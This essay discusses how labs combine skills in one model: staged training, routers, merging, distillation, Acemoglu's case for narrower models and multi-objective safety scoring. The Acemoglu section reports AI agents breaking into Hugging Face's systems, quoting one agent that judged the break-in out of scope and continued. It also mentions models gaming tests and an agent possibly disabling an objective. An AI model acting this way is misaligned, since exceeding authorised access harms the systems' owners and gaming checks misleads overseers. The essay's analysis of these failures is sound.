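In the safety experiments by Huang and colleagues described earlier, a second stage of training on short refusals roughly halved a model's reasoning accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained a different model on safety and reasoning together, and it scored almost as well on general tests as before. The models and methods differed in other ways, so the order of training doesn't explain the whole gap between the results. A model trained in stages forgets less if the lab mixes some of the old material into the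 new stage, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

Training in stages is still attractive because a lab can tune each stage separately and repeat the last one without rerunning the earlier ones.

### Separate models behind a router

A lab can avoid forgetting altogether by keeping a specialist model for each kind of work and using a router, a program that sends each request to one of them. Suppose each of two specialists scores 80 on its own kind of work and 60 on the other, and a single generalist scores 75 on both. If the router chooses correctly with probability *r*, the specialists average 80*r* + 60(1 − *r*), which beats the generalist only when *r* is above 75%.

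OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router divided requests mainly by difficulty rather than by subject, but the launch showed how much a system like this can depend on its router. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result.

A router cannot help with a request that needs both skills, because either specialist will do half the job badly. The lab can instead use the specialists in sequence, as Kim and Lee did with their solver and translator. The pair was far more accurate than a single model that had to be both correct and convincing. However, each request then requires running two models, and the second can misdescribe what the first did.

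### Merging and distilling specialists

Specialists can also become one model after training. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé, Couairon and colleagues started from one pretrained model, trained a copy on each reward and averaged the copies' parameters:

merged parameters = *w* × coding parameters + (1 − *w*) × writing parameters

Averaging can work here because the copies share a starting point and do not move far from it, whereas averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. In tests that included text, images and simulated movement, the merged models came close to the frontier that Ramé and colleagues got by training on weighted sums, and sometimes beat it. The main advantage of merging was that it needed fewer training runs. To try nine weights, a lab would need nine runs with a weighted sum but only two with merging, since averaging takes almost no time. The method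 becomes less reliable as the copies move further apart, which is a concern now that labs use much more reinforcement learning than in 2023.

Distillation doesn't require the specialists' parameters to be compatible, because a single new model learns from their outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2. It trained specialists from the same base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for the final model, along with data for writing and general questions. The final model was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own areas, and further reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. In that stage, DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together to avoid the forgetting that comes with separate stages.

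Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which the new model writes its own answers and the specialists grade them token by token. The new model therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, rather than only examples of specialists' answers.

These results are good evidence that one model can have several skills with little loss, even if it is easier to develop them separately. The evidence is strongest for skills such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check much of the work. Distillation can't supply a quality that none of the specialists has. If the coding specialist explains its code badly and the writing specialist has only written stories, the new model can't learn from either of them how to explain code well.

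### Acemoglu's case for narrower models

The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu thinks labs are wrong to put so many skills into one model. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that labs repeatedly retrain an entire language model to score well on one kind of task after another. Each round adds a capability but may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He recommends using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

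In Acemoglu's main example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was out of scope, but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu also notes that Anthropic attributed its own agents' breaches partly to recklessness in narrowly pursuing a task.

There is plenty of evidence that models game narrow metrics. The claim that retraining a model for many tasks distorts it is less well supported, and Acemoglu calls it a suspicion that can't be confirmed because the models are so complex. The forgetting seen in staged training supports him, but DeepSeek's results suggest that labs can avoid much of that forgetting. The Hugging Face incident doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because an agent trained for a single task and rewarded only for completing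 it would have had the same incentive to break in.

A simple metric can also be easy to game. The share of tests that a program passes is simple, but a program can game it by recognising the tests. Lean's check of a proof is simple and very hard to game, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the proof. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating measurable work from the rest, and confining a model to one domain doesn't do this, because a single domain can contain both. In law, for example, a program can check whether the cases cited in a brief exist, but not whether the brief gives a client good advice.

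The economist Joshua Gans (2026) raises a different objection in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He describes the proposal as "walls on use" rather than guardrails in training, and argues that such walls would have prevented most of the ways people use AI today and would leave experimentation to a few. He would rather deal with the risks as they appear, as societies do with people's faults. He discloses that his own startup would suffer under strict rules. His objection is weaker for harms that cannot be reversed. It also does not apply to better metrics, which a lab can adopt without confining its models to one domain.

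### The case for several explicit objectives

Some safety researchers want a single agent to have more objectives. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that any one goal precise enough to act on will leave out something people care about. An agent told only to make people happy might take away their freedom. If it also has to protect their autonomy, each objective limits the harm the agent can do in pursuit of the other.

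A plain weighted sum gives limited protection, because a large enough gain on one objective can pay for any loss on another. Smith and colleagues therefore favour a score in which losses count for more than gains. One function with this shape is 1 − e^(−*z*), where *z* is the change in an objective. Suppose an agent can choose between three actions:

| Action | Change in task | Change in safety | Plain sum | Sum after the function |
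|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | +3 | −2 | 1 | −5.4 |
| Cautious | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reckless action scores higher under the plain sum, but the cautious one scores higher under the transformed sum. A gain on the task can add at most 1 to the transformed score, so it can't make up for a safety loss of more than about 0.69. In a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, Smith and colleagues found that an agent with a flexible, conservative trade-off learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before it could work on its task.

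Smith and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate. More objectives can combine in many more ways, which may make the agent harder to predict. An agent with conflicting objectives might have a reason to disable one of them. With enough objectives and enough caution, it might never act, just as the simulated firm with eight goals never improved. Smith and colleagues think such inaction could sometimes be useful, because an agent that cannot find an acceptable action has a good reason to ask a person.

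A commenter on their essay pointed out that any agent which combines its objectives into a score is still maximising one thing, much as Jensen would have said. The commenter still saw advantages in keeping the objectives separate, because people can inspect each value and change how the agent combines them while it is running. Ordinary training on a weighted sum allows neither, because it adjusts the model's parameters using the combined reward, and the finished model need not contain a separate estimate of safety or clarity that anyone could read or adjust. A lab can still record each score during training and see whether one declines, but to change the balance it would have to train the model again or merge specialists in different proportions.

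Acemoglu's proposal is compatible with this one because his limits what work a model does, while this one concerns how the model should do it. A legal model could work only on contracts and still have separate objectives for accuracy, clarity and staying within its authority. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent had identified the break-in as out of scope. It needed an objective or a firm limit that made staying in scope more important than finishing the task.
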